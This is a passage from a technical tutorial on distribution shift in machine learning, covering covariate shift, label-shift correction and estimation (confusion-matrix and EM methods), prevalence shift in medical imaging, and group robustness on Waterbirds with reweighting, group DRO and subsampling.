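Other nonparametric results are more favourable to least squares. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, cites earlier work in which least squares without any penalty transferred better than a standard smoothing method with a fixed window, and about as well as one that picks the best window at each point. His own theory is based on how much of the target lies where the source density is low. It covers distributions with unlimited range, for which the transfer exponent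 is infinite. Suppose the source density falls off as x⁻² for large x and the target density as x⁻³, so that extreme inputs are rarer in the target. For a function of one input with limited slope, a nearest-neighbour method then learns from source data at the usual rate of n^(−2/3), up to logarithms. Swapping the source and target slows the rate to about n^(−1/3).

All these results assume that the class contains the true function. Even a very flexible class can leave it out, for example if the class contains only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, drop the assumption for kernel ridge regression. They prove that the fitted function converges to the best approximation in the class for the source without weights, and for the target with importance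 weights, as with the two lines. If the class contains the true function, both approximations equal it and the weights make no difference in the limit.

### Are large networks well-specified?

Ge and colleagues argue that their assumption fits modern practice, because large models are expressive enough to make most problems "approximately" well-specified. If this is right, covariate shift should rarely be a reason to abandon ERM when training a large neural network.

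The argument has some merit. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that adding parameters brings a model class closer to containing the true function, and they cite experiments and theory in which larger models handled covariate shift better. In the line example, adding a third parameter eliminated the regret.

Extra parameters help with one condition for transfer but make another harder to meet. For example, the cubic formed by adding any multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2) to x² still fits x² at 0, 1 and 2, because the product is zero at all three points. This does no harm if the target has the same three inputs. But the product is 6 at x = 3, so the cubics give different predictions there, and the source data do not determine which one ERM will pick. A network with more parameters than training examples has a great many ways to change its predictions elsewhere without changing its fit to the source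 data. Its predictions outside the source data therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the empirical risk.

The theorem of Ge and colleagues excludes this situation. It requires the training loss to have a single minimum, though this condition is relaxed for some special models. The lower bound also requires positive definite Fisher information matrices, which rules out directions that the data leave undetermined. They leave removing these conditions to future work. For logistic regression with d inputs, their guarantee also requires a sample size of order d⁴ or more, which is a trillion examples for d = 1,000, though they say this threshold may be far from tight. So unweighted maximum likelihood has been proved optimal for models much smaller than their data, but its optimality for large networks is a conjecture.

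The limited theory for models with more parameters than examples is mixed. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) studies linear regression in very high dimensions as a simplified stand-in for such models. Its optimal estimator first transforms the inputs, using the transformation that minimises the target risk. Gogolashvili and colleagues recount an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which importance weights lost their effect as a neural network trained. We cannot infer from this whether the network's unweighted solution is the best one for the target.

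It is also unclear how close "approximately" has to be. Suppose the true relation in the running example is a straight line plus 0.1x², with noise of variance 1. The curvature is now a tenth of what it was, so the regret of the unweighted line falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, or 0.003. Weighting removes this regret but adds about 1.6/n in variance, so ordinary least squares is better up to roughly 500 examples and weighting is better beyond that. Even a small misspecification is therefore worth correcting when the dataset is large enough, and large networks usually train on large datasets.

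The size of the shift matters too. If no importance weight exceeds B, a model's mean squared distance from the true function is at most B times as large on the target as on the source. If a network's mean squared distance is 0.001 on the source and B = 4.5, the network is also accurate on the target, where the distance is at most 0.0045. With B = 1,000, the distance on the target could be as large as 1, and no test on source data would reliably detect the error.

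## Label shift: a diagnostic classifier where the disease is rarer

Under label shift, ERM can fail even when the model class contains every possible rule, whereas under covariate shift it can fail because the class is too narrow. Of the four flu rules, "cough means flu" is the best where 20% of people have flu, but "never flu" is the best where 5% do, and the source data give no reason to choose "never flu". If the model outputs probabilities, one can often correct them for the new flu rate without retraining.

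Let S stand for the source and T for the target. P(x|y) needs no subscript because it is the same in both. For any class y, Bayes' rule gives

P_S(y|x) = P(x|y) · P_S(y) / P_S(x) and P_T(y|x) = P(x|y) · P_T(y) / P_T(x).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes P(x|y):

P_T(y|x) = w_y · P_S(y|x) · P_S(x)/P_T(x), where w_y = P_T(y)/P_S(y).

The weight w_y is the importance weight of class y. The last ratio is the same for every class, so it drops out once we require the probabilities to add up to one:

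P_T(y|x) = w_y P_S(y|x) / Σ_k w_k P_S(k|x).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-class version. He stresses that the result concerns true probabilities, so it holds however one estimates them. If the source probabilities are wrong, the corrected ones will be wrong too.

In the flu example, the weights are 0.25 for flu and 1.19 for no flu, and the source probability of flu for a cougher is 0.6. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for flu and 1.19 × 0.4 ≈ 0.475 for no flu, so the corrected probability of flu is 0.15/0.625 = 0.24. This matches the target population, where 30 of 125 coughers have flu.

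The correction also gives a new threshold for the old output. Write s for the source probability of flu, w1 for the weight of flu and w0 for the weight of no flu. Flu is the more probable class in the target when w1·s is larger than w0·(1 − s), that is, when

s > w0/(w0 + w1).

Without a shift, both weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Here the threshold is 1.19/1.44, or about 0.83. The 0.6 for a patient with a cough is above the old threshold but below the new one, so a cough no longer justifies the diagnosis.

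This assumes that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. Elkan shows more generally that, if correct decisions carry no loss, the classifier should predict flu when its probability is at least the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed case. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for the corrected probability is 0.1, so the classifier should still diagnose flu in a cougher whose probability is 0.24.

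The same formula applies when researchers cause the label shift themselves by balancing the training data. *Attention-Driven CNNs as a Strong Default for HER2 Prediction from DCE-MRI* (2026) describes networks that use breast scans to predict whether a tumour is HER2-positive, which affects the choice of treatment. Half of each training batch was positive, but only about 24% of the lesions in the study were. The weights are therefore 0.48 for positives and 1.52 for negatives, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.76. In a search on the study's validation data, the best threshold for every model was between 0.65 and 0.75.

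Instead of correcting the outputs, one can retrain by importance-weighted ERM, with one weight per class. In the flu source, the weights count the 80 false alarms of "cough means flu" as 95 and its 80 missed cases as 20, for a weighted error of 11.5%. "Never flu" misses 200 cases, which count as 50, for a weighted error of 5%, so weighted ERM selects it. As under covariate shift, retraining mainly helps when the model class is narrow. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and adjusting the decisions afterwards, because he finds that changing the class balance has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners.

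### What the shift leaves intact

With two classes, the correction multiplies everyone's odds of flu by w1/w0, here 0.21, so the ranking of cases stays the same. Label shift also doesn't change measures that depend only on how scores are distributed within each class. For example, sensitivity, the share of people with flu whom the rule detects, is 60% in both populations. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with flu scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it (counting ties as half), is 0.75 in both.

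The rule's predictive value falls because flu is rarer in the target. In the source, 60% of the people it diagnoses have flu, but in the target only 24% do. Calibration fails for the same reason. In a calibrated model, 60% of the cases given a probability of 0.6 are positive, and a model that meets this condition in the source won't meet it in the target.

With three or more classes, the correction can even change how patients rank by their probability of a disease. Suppose flu, colds and hay fever make up 50%, 40% and 10% of cases in the source and 50%, 10% and 40% in the target. Before the correction, one patient has a 40% probability of flu and 60% of a cold, and another has a 50% probability of flu and 50% of hay fever. After it, the first patient's probability of flu is 73% and the second's is 20%, although flu is equally common in the source and target.

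If the classes do not overlap, as with clearly legible digits, every source probability is 0 or 1 and the correction does not change it. The best decisions are therefore the same at any prevalence, and the ERM classifier transfers without adjustment, provided that its rule separates the classes. The source must contain examples of every class, because the weight for an absent disease would be infinite.

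Real classes usually overlap a little. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that under label shift a classifier's accuracy cannot fall below its accuracy on its worst class. A test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy is therefore right at least 99% of the time at any prevalence, and its target regret is at most one percentage point. But if only one person in 1,000 has the disease, 91% of the test's positive results are false alarms, and a classifier that diagnosed nobody would have a tenth of the test's error rate.

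### Estimating the new rate from predictions

The correction requires the target's class frequencies, which medical records or surveys sometimes provide. Otherwise, one can estimate them from the source data and unlabelled target inputs. Simply counting the target cases that the classifier labels as flu can overestimate how common flu is. In the example, this gives 12.5% instead of the true 5%, because most of the cases labelled as flu are false alarms.

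False alarms occur at a known rate, however. On the source, the rule labels 60% of people with flu and 10% of people without it as having flu. These rates depend only on P(X|Y), so they also hold in the target. If p is the target's flu rate, the share of predicted flu is

0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p.

Setting this equal to 0.125 gives p = 5%. The raw share equals p only at the source rate of 20%. It is too high when flu is rarer and too low when flu is more common.

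Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call their version of this method black-box shift estimation, and trace the idea to epidemiologists in the 1960s. With K classes there are K equations, which they write as

q = Cw.

Here q_i is the share of target cases that the classifier assigns to class i, and w is the vector of class weights. C is the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the share of source cases that belong to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. Inverting C gives w = C⁻¹q. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, because C accounts for its errors.

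The method requires P(X|Y) to be fixed, every class in the target to occur in the source, and C to be invertible. In the flu example, the last condition means the rule must predict flu at different rates for people with and without flu. The rule "never flu" predicts flu for 0% of both groups, so its output gives no information about p. If some classes are never predicted, Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of hard decisions, or merging classes.

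A barely invertible matrix amplifies sampling noise. Because the slope in the flu equation is 0.5, any error in the share of predicted flu doubles when we solve for p. Even if we know the classifier's error rates exactly, the 95% margin around an estimate of 5% is about four percentage points with 1,000 target cases. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the weights is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C. For a perfect classifier, σ is the frequency of the rarest source class, so they recommend equal class sizes when one can choose which examples to label.

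Noise can make an estimate negative. If 90 of 1,000 target cases have a cough, the equation gives a flu rate of −2%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining, because with a negative weight, errors would lower the training loss. A share of coughers far below 10% would suggest that P(X|Y) has changed, since a change in the flu rate alone could not produce it.

One can test for a shift before correcting for it, to avoid correcting for one that has not happened. Under the three conditions, the class frequencies have changed exactly when the distribution of predictions has, so the test only has to compare predictions, which is much easier than comparing images. Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by removing some of the 5s from the source data. When half of the 5s were removed, their test detected the change more often than a leading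 test that compared the images directly.

### Maximum likelihood

Counting predictions ignores the classifier's confidence in each one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use its predicted probabilities instead. They look for the class frequencies that make the target inputs most likely, using expectation-maximisation (EM), an iterative algorithm, starting from the source frequencies.

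1. In the expectation step, correct every target case's probabilities with the formula above, as if the current estimate of the class frequencies were right.
2. In the maximisation step, average the corrected probabilities over all target cases. The averages are the new estimate.

In the flu example, the first estimate is 20%, so the first expectation step leaves the probabilities at 0.6 for coughers and 0.1 for the others. Their average is 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 16.3%. Correcting for a rate of 16.3% lowers the probabilities to 0.54 and 0.08 and their average to 13.7%. The estimate keeps falling towards 5%, where the corrected probabilities are 0.24 and 0.023 and their average is again 5%.

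EM takes roughly 35 rounds to get within 0.1 percentage points of 5%, because coughing is weak evidence of flu. If the inputs identified the class with certainty, one round would be enough. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in an experiment with 20 input features. With P(X|Y) fixed, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the class frequencies, so any local maximum is also the global one, despite their warning that EM can stop at a local maximum.

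In that experiment, a neural network was trained on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes and tested on sets of 1,000 cases with different class frequencies. The whole procedure was repeated ten times.

| True share of class 1 | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
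| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM gave the better estimates under strong shifts, though both methods' estimates were too close to the training share of 50%. Decisions based on these rough estimates were still nearly as accurate as those based on the true shares. In a companion paper, Latinne et al. (2001) report that the same procedure raised the accuracy of a logistic regression by 5.8% when labelling maps from remote-sensing data.

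Unlike the confusion-matrix method, EM needs calibrated source probabilities. Suppose the flu model is overconfident and gives coughers a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6. Its decisions don't change, so the confusion-matrix method still gives 5%, but EM now settles at 16.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe a partial remedy from later work, which replaces the source class frequencies in the formula with the model's average prediction on held-out source data. That average is 24% here, and using it improves the EM estimate to 11.8%, still more than twice the true rate.

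The fuller remedy is to calibrate the model on held-out source data first. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which EM with such calibration clearly outperformed confusion-matrix methods. Calibration also matters when the flu rate is estimated from the confusion matrix, because an accurate rate doesn't correct the individual probabilities. A model that gave coughers a probability of 0.9 would still diagnose them all at the new threshold of 0.83.

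### Newer estimators and their margins of error

Zhang and colleagues propose an estimator that needs a weaker form of calibration. It first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the current class frequencies, and adds the resulting label to the count. Their estimator beat EM on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. It relies on a classifier that is confident and right about most cases. In the flu example, the confident predictions are all for people without a cough, so the method would start from a flu rate of zero and stay there.

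When there are hundreds of classes, many have too few target cases for a reliable estimate. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a prior distribution over the class frequencies to EM. In the maximisation step, the prior works much like adding imaginary cases to each class, and their algorithm adjusts the number added as it runs. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the divergence between estimated and true frequencies was up to 40% lower than with the best earlier methods. For a version that updates after each new case, the reduction was up to 12%.

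These methods return a single estimate, which users often treat as exact. Li, Han and Ma (2026) show in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* how this affects prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should contain the true one 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target examples, sets based on estimated weights contained the true label less than 90% of the time, even though the estimates were right on average.

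Li and colleagues instead compute a range for each weight. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every share of predicted labels, and keep all the weights compatible with some combination of values inside these intervals. They then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. The ranges are valid for any sample size, and Li and colleagues prove that these ranges are never wider than those from an earlier method that inverts a matrix of intervals.

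These intervals can still be wide. Suppose 1,000 source and 1,000 target cases have exactly the proportions in the flu table. With normal approximations for the individual intervals, the 95% range for the target's flu rate runs from 0% to about 21%, so we cannot rule out that the rate is unchanged. With 10,000 cases of each, the range runs from about 1% to 9%. This settles the decision, because "never flu" is the best rule whenever the flu rate is below one in seven.

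### Medical images under changed prevalence

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of label shift in 30 tasks that involve classifying medical images, such as X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy images. They trained one neural network per task and held back 30% of the images to represent the hospital where doctors would use the network. The development test set had equal class sizes. From the held-back images, they drew test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest.

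Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, even after temperature scaling, the standard remedy. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme but never changes which class scores highest. The correction for label shift instead adds log w_y to the raw score of class y. Godau and colleagues therefore added a constant for each class and fitted it on development data with the class weights in the loss. This kept the calibration error close to zero at every imbalance they tried and reduced the error rate by an average of 25% relative to the uncorrected networks.

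Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to other prevalences, and neither did some performance scores. Without recalibration, accuracy differed between the development test set and deployment by up to 0.18, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, differed by up to 0.46. AUROC was stable, as expected in theory. Only one of 53 papers that used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

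Godau and colleagues gave the new method the true deployment prevalences, but it also worked when they added random errors. The later journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that one can estimate the prevalences accurately from the data. In the 2023 experiments, the deployment images came from the same datasets as the training images, and only the class frequencies differed. The results therefore show how well the correction works when P(X|Y) is fixed.

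Real hospitals differ in more than how common the disease is, but correcting for prevalence can still help. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* (2026), benign cases made up 73.9% of the development patients and 52.2% of the test patients, and correcting for this difference reduced the calibration error.

In other cases, prevalence may not explain why the threshold fails. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how a model was introduced at two screening services. The model's AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective study, but with the initial thresholds it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, more than the services wanted. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

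Moving the threshold helps only if the ranking is still good. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) tested heart-sound classifiers on a varied collection of recordings, 20.5% of them abnormal. Choosing a new threshold for these recordings made very little difference. The best model's average precision was only 0.41, compared with 0.21 for random guessing. Average precision measures how well a model ranks abnormal recordings above normal ones.

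### When the disease also looks different

If P(X|Y) changes, the estimators can be wrong with no sign of an error. Suppose the flu rate stays at 20%, but a new strain makes only 22.5% of flu patients cough instead of 60%. The share of people who cough is then 0.2 × 0.225 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 12.5%, exactly as in the label-shift target. Both estimators again return a flu rate of 5%. The corrected model then gives people without a cough a 2.3% chance of flu, although 17.7% of them have it.

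A change in prevalence can also be mistaken for an effect of the scanner. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) presents a method for hospitals whose scanners differ, and it assumes that prevalence is roughly the same in both places. The method therefore attributes a change in the model's outputs to the scanner, whereas a label-shift estimator would attribute it to a change in prevalence.

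Recording more inputs lets us partly check the label shift assumption. If we also record fever, as in an example from the 2024 lecture slides *Lecture 3*, the estimated flu rate implies how often cough and fever should occur together in the target. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check, which compares the reweighted source inputs with the target inputs. A clear mismatch is evidence against pure label shift, while a match is weaker evidence for it. If coughing is the only input, the two always match when the estimated rate is between 0% and 100%.

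Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, tested what happens when class frequencies change a lot and P(X|Y) changes moderately. Their example is COVID-19, where the share of positive cases rose and fell while treatments, patients' ages and the virus also changed. Their benchmark uses 14 image, text and tabular datasets, each with several domains, such as different hospitals or years. P(X|Y) varies naturally between these domains. To change the class frequencies, they resampled the target data at five levels of severity, from no added shift to a severe one. This gave 560 source-target pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

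In one comparison, popular domain adaptation methods, which also train on unlabelled target inputs, often beat ordinary ERM on the source when the class frequencies changed little or not at all. Under severe changes, most of them did worse than ERM. Many of these methods try to make source and target inputs look alike to the model. If 20% of source patients and 5% of target patients have flu, a perfect match requires some healthy target patients to look like flu patients to the model.

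Garg and colleagues then added two corrections to the adaptation methods. During training, they balanced the classes in both the source and the target, using the model's predictions as provisional labels for the target. After training, they estimated the target's class frequencies and applied the posterior correction. Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class frequencies shifted substantially, and changed it by less than half a point when they did not shift.

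The best method depended on the type of data. FixMatch, which trains on its own confident predictions, did best on images when combined with both corrections. CDANN, which aligns source and target, did best on tabular data, also with both corrections. Ordinary ERM with only the posterior correction was best overall on text.

The estimators helped here even though P(X|Y) had changed, so their guarantees did not apply. How much they helped depended on how P(X|Y) had changed, and Garg and colleagues have no theory of which changes are harmless. Garg and colleagues also had to decide when to stop training without using target labels, because a real user would have none. Stopping when target accuracy peaked would have raised accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

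## Changed group proportions: birds and their backgrounds

Class frequencies can stay the same while the mix of examples within each class changes. Photographs of gulls might come mostly from beaches in the source and mostly from city parks in the target. A classifier that has learned to recognise beaches will then fail, even though the gulls themselves look the same. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) calls this subpopulation shift, meaning that the source and target contain the same groups in different proportions.

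The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then pasted each bird onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists the sizes of the four groups:

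| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet. It classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the training set, so a 40% error there adds less than half a percentage point to the average error.

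### Which kind of shift this is

Changing how often each type of bird appears on each background is close to pure covariate shift if the input is the whole image. The bird determines the label, so P(Y|X) hardly changes. The same change is conditional shift if the input is only the background. In the training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land. If half the birds of each type were on each background, both figures would be 23%. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label need not hold in the target.

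A model that recognises every bird makes no errors in any group, so it is the best model for the source and for every other mixture of the groups. If some birds are hard to recognise, the best model for the source may not be the best for other mixtures. In the source, landbirds outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1, so "landbird" is usually the best guess for a blurred bird on land, but it may be a bad guess in the target. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on the source distribution.

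Blurred birds are unlikely to explain most of the 40% error. The network correctly classified all 56 waterbirds on land in its training set but misclassified 40% of new images from its worst group, so it had failed to generalise from a few examples. Its architecture was not the obstacle either. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same type of network by ERM on several versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when backgrounds were balanced in training, 73.8% when 95% of them matched the bird and 38.4% when all of them did. The model from the 95% version therefore had a target regret of at least 18 points on the worst group.

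### Why a large network learns the background

A small example shows how ERM can go wrong even when a perfect rule is available. It simplifies a linear model that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analyse in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Waterbirds have the label +1 and landbirds −1. The model has three kinds of input feature:

- The background is +1 for water and −1 for land.
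- The bird's shape is +√0.1 (about 0.32) for a waterbird and −√0.1 for a landbird. It is always right, but its signal is weaker.
- Each training image has a private feature, which is 1 for that image and 0 for all others. It stands for the incidental details that let a large network memorise single images.

Suppose we train this model on 20 images, 19 with a matching background and one without. We use gradient descent on squared error, starting with all weights at zero, and the trained model fits all 20 images exactly. On new images, the background contributes 0.59 to the score and the shape 0.31. When the background matches, they add up to 0.90 in favour of the right answer. When it does not match, the total is 0.31 − 0.59, or about −0.27, and the model is wrong. It classified the one mismatched training image correctly only because that image's private feature contributed 1.27.

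A model that used only the shape would also fit all 20 images. Gradient descent doesn't reach that model because, when the weights start at zero, it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 3.1 for the solution gradient descent finds and 10 for the shape-only model.

More data with the same proportions would solve the problem. With 190 matching images and 10 exceptions, the background contributes 0.18 and the shape 0.80, so the model classifies both kinds of new image correctly. As the dataset grows, the background's contribution goes to zero. The failure therefore comes from having few exceptions and from a training method that leads to small weights.

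Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this for noisy features. A model that relies on the background has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that relies on a noisier bird feature has to memorise a fixed share of all images. If there are few enough exceptions, using the background requires smaller weights. Under their conditions, a large enough linear model is wrong at least two thirds of the time on its worst group. The theorem requires at most one exception in 2,001 examples, and Waterbirds has one in 20, but simulations with one in ten followed the same pattern. With the groups weighted equally in training, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

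Later experiments support the role of memorisation. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) trained models on artificial data with and without features specific to each example. Without these features, ERM first learned the spurious feature but then switched to the reliable one, which was the only way to fit the exceptions. When the example-specific features were included, ERM memorised the exceptions and kept relying on the spurious feature. *FairDropout* (2025) studied CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used here for recognising blond hair. Fewer than 1% of the images show blond men, and an ERM network did much better on training images from this minority group than on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes such gaps to a small share of neurons that memorise the minority examples.

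### Why reweighting fades

Importance weighting removed the regret when we fitted a line to a curve, so it is a natural remedy here too. Giving all four groups equal influence would mean weighting each waterbird on land about 62 times as heavily as each landbird on land.

This makes little difference to a network that can fit every training image. If every loss is zero, any weighted average of the losses is also zero, so the weights don't favour one perfect fit over another. In the experiment mentioned under covariate shift, from *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that after enough training the result was indistinguishable from unweighted ERM for most weight ratios between 1:256 and 256:1. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss, restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common form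 of regularisation, did not.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends this to methods that can change the weights during training. At each step, such a method may give the examples any weights q₁, …, qₙ that add up to one, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This family includes ERM, importance weighting and most methods that give more weight to examples with high losses.

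Their argument is simplest for a linear model with parameters θ and squared error. With learning rate η, each step is

θ ← θ − η Σ qᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ to θ. The weights change the combination, but the total change in θ is always a linear combination of these n vectors. If the model has more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Every method in the family that reaches zero training error from the same starting point therefore ends at the same model. In the 20-image example, the background contributes 0.59 whether the exception counts once or 19 times.

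Zhai and colleagues checked this with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, importance weighting and a method with changing weights all converged to the same linear model.

Classification usually uses the logistic loss, which approaches zero without reaching it, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction matters. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explain how fixed weights lose their effect in this case in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Zhai and colleagues prove that when the weights change, a linear model still approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Counting an example more often doesn't change that example's position, so the boundary stays in the same place.

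They also prove that very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error make almost the same predictions under any method in the family, because such networks behave nearly like linear models throughout training. The proof assumes that the example weights settle at positive values, that the learning rate is small and that training continues until convergence. If a weak L2 penalty still lets the training error fall below ε, predictions differ from those of ERM by at most the order of √ε. A penalty therefore has to be strong enough to prevent a near-perfect fit if it is to change the predictions substantially.

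Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have limited width, that people often stop training early, and that early stopping lets some of these methods beat ERM on easy tasks.

### Group DRO and strong regularisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over a set of possible target distributions. In group DRO, this set contains every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is an average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The objective is therefore

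minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g).

In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group and raise it exponentially with the group's current loss. They then rescale the weights to add up to one and take a gradient step on the weighted loss. If a network has near-zero loss on every training image, its worst-group training loss is near zero too, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. They therefore also tried to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by multiplying the usual L2 penalty by 10,000 or by training for a single pass through the data.

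| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse. A restricted network will make some errors, and the average loss is lowest when they fall on the smallest groups. The best line for the source was least accurate at the rare input x = 2 for the same reason. Group DRO has to keep the loss low in every group, and with strong regularisation most of this benefit also appeared on new images.

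With standard regularisation, group DRO beat ERM by 17 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, although both fitted the training set perfectly. The theory of Zhai and colleagues predicts no difference for an extremely wide network trained to convergence, so it does not fully describe this ResNet-50. The prediction held on CelebA, where both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A strong L2 penalty raised this to 86.7% for group DRO and lowered it to 37.8% for ERM.

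Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added a term proportional to 1/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

With all methods tuned, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal group weights and 91.4% for group DRO. These fixed weights thus achieved most of the gain once regularisation and early stopping prevented a perfect fit. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Fixed weights did not help there, with worst-group accuracy at 66.4% for ERM, 64.8% for equal weights and 77.7% for group DRO.

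### Why discarding data helps

A simpler remedy is to discard images at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. In the 20-image example, it leaves one matching image and one exception. The background then contributes nothing and the shape contributes 0.17, so the model classifies both kinds of new image correctly. Discarding images succeeds where reweighting fails because the model no longer has to fit the discarded examples.

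In the 2020 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, larger models had a higher worst-group error than smaller ones when trained with reweighting, but a lower one when trained on balanced subsets. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) offers another explanation, based on the most extreme examples in each group. Suppose two classes lie along a line and each is normally distributed around its own centre. The max-margin boundary is halfway between the closest training points of the two classes. The most extreme of 3,498 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from the centre, while the most extreme of 56 is about 2.3. The larger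 class therefore pushes the boundary about 0.65 standard deviations towards the smaller one. Equal class sizes remove this effect on average.

When the groups rather than the classes are unequal in size, the boundary tilts and the prediction depends partly on the background. If the features are uniformly distributed, large and moderately small groups both extend almost to the same limits, so discarding data brings no such benefit. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the main features of a network trained on Waterbirds do have tails. Their theorems cover linear classifiers, so they suggest only that these tails may contribute to the success of subsampling.

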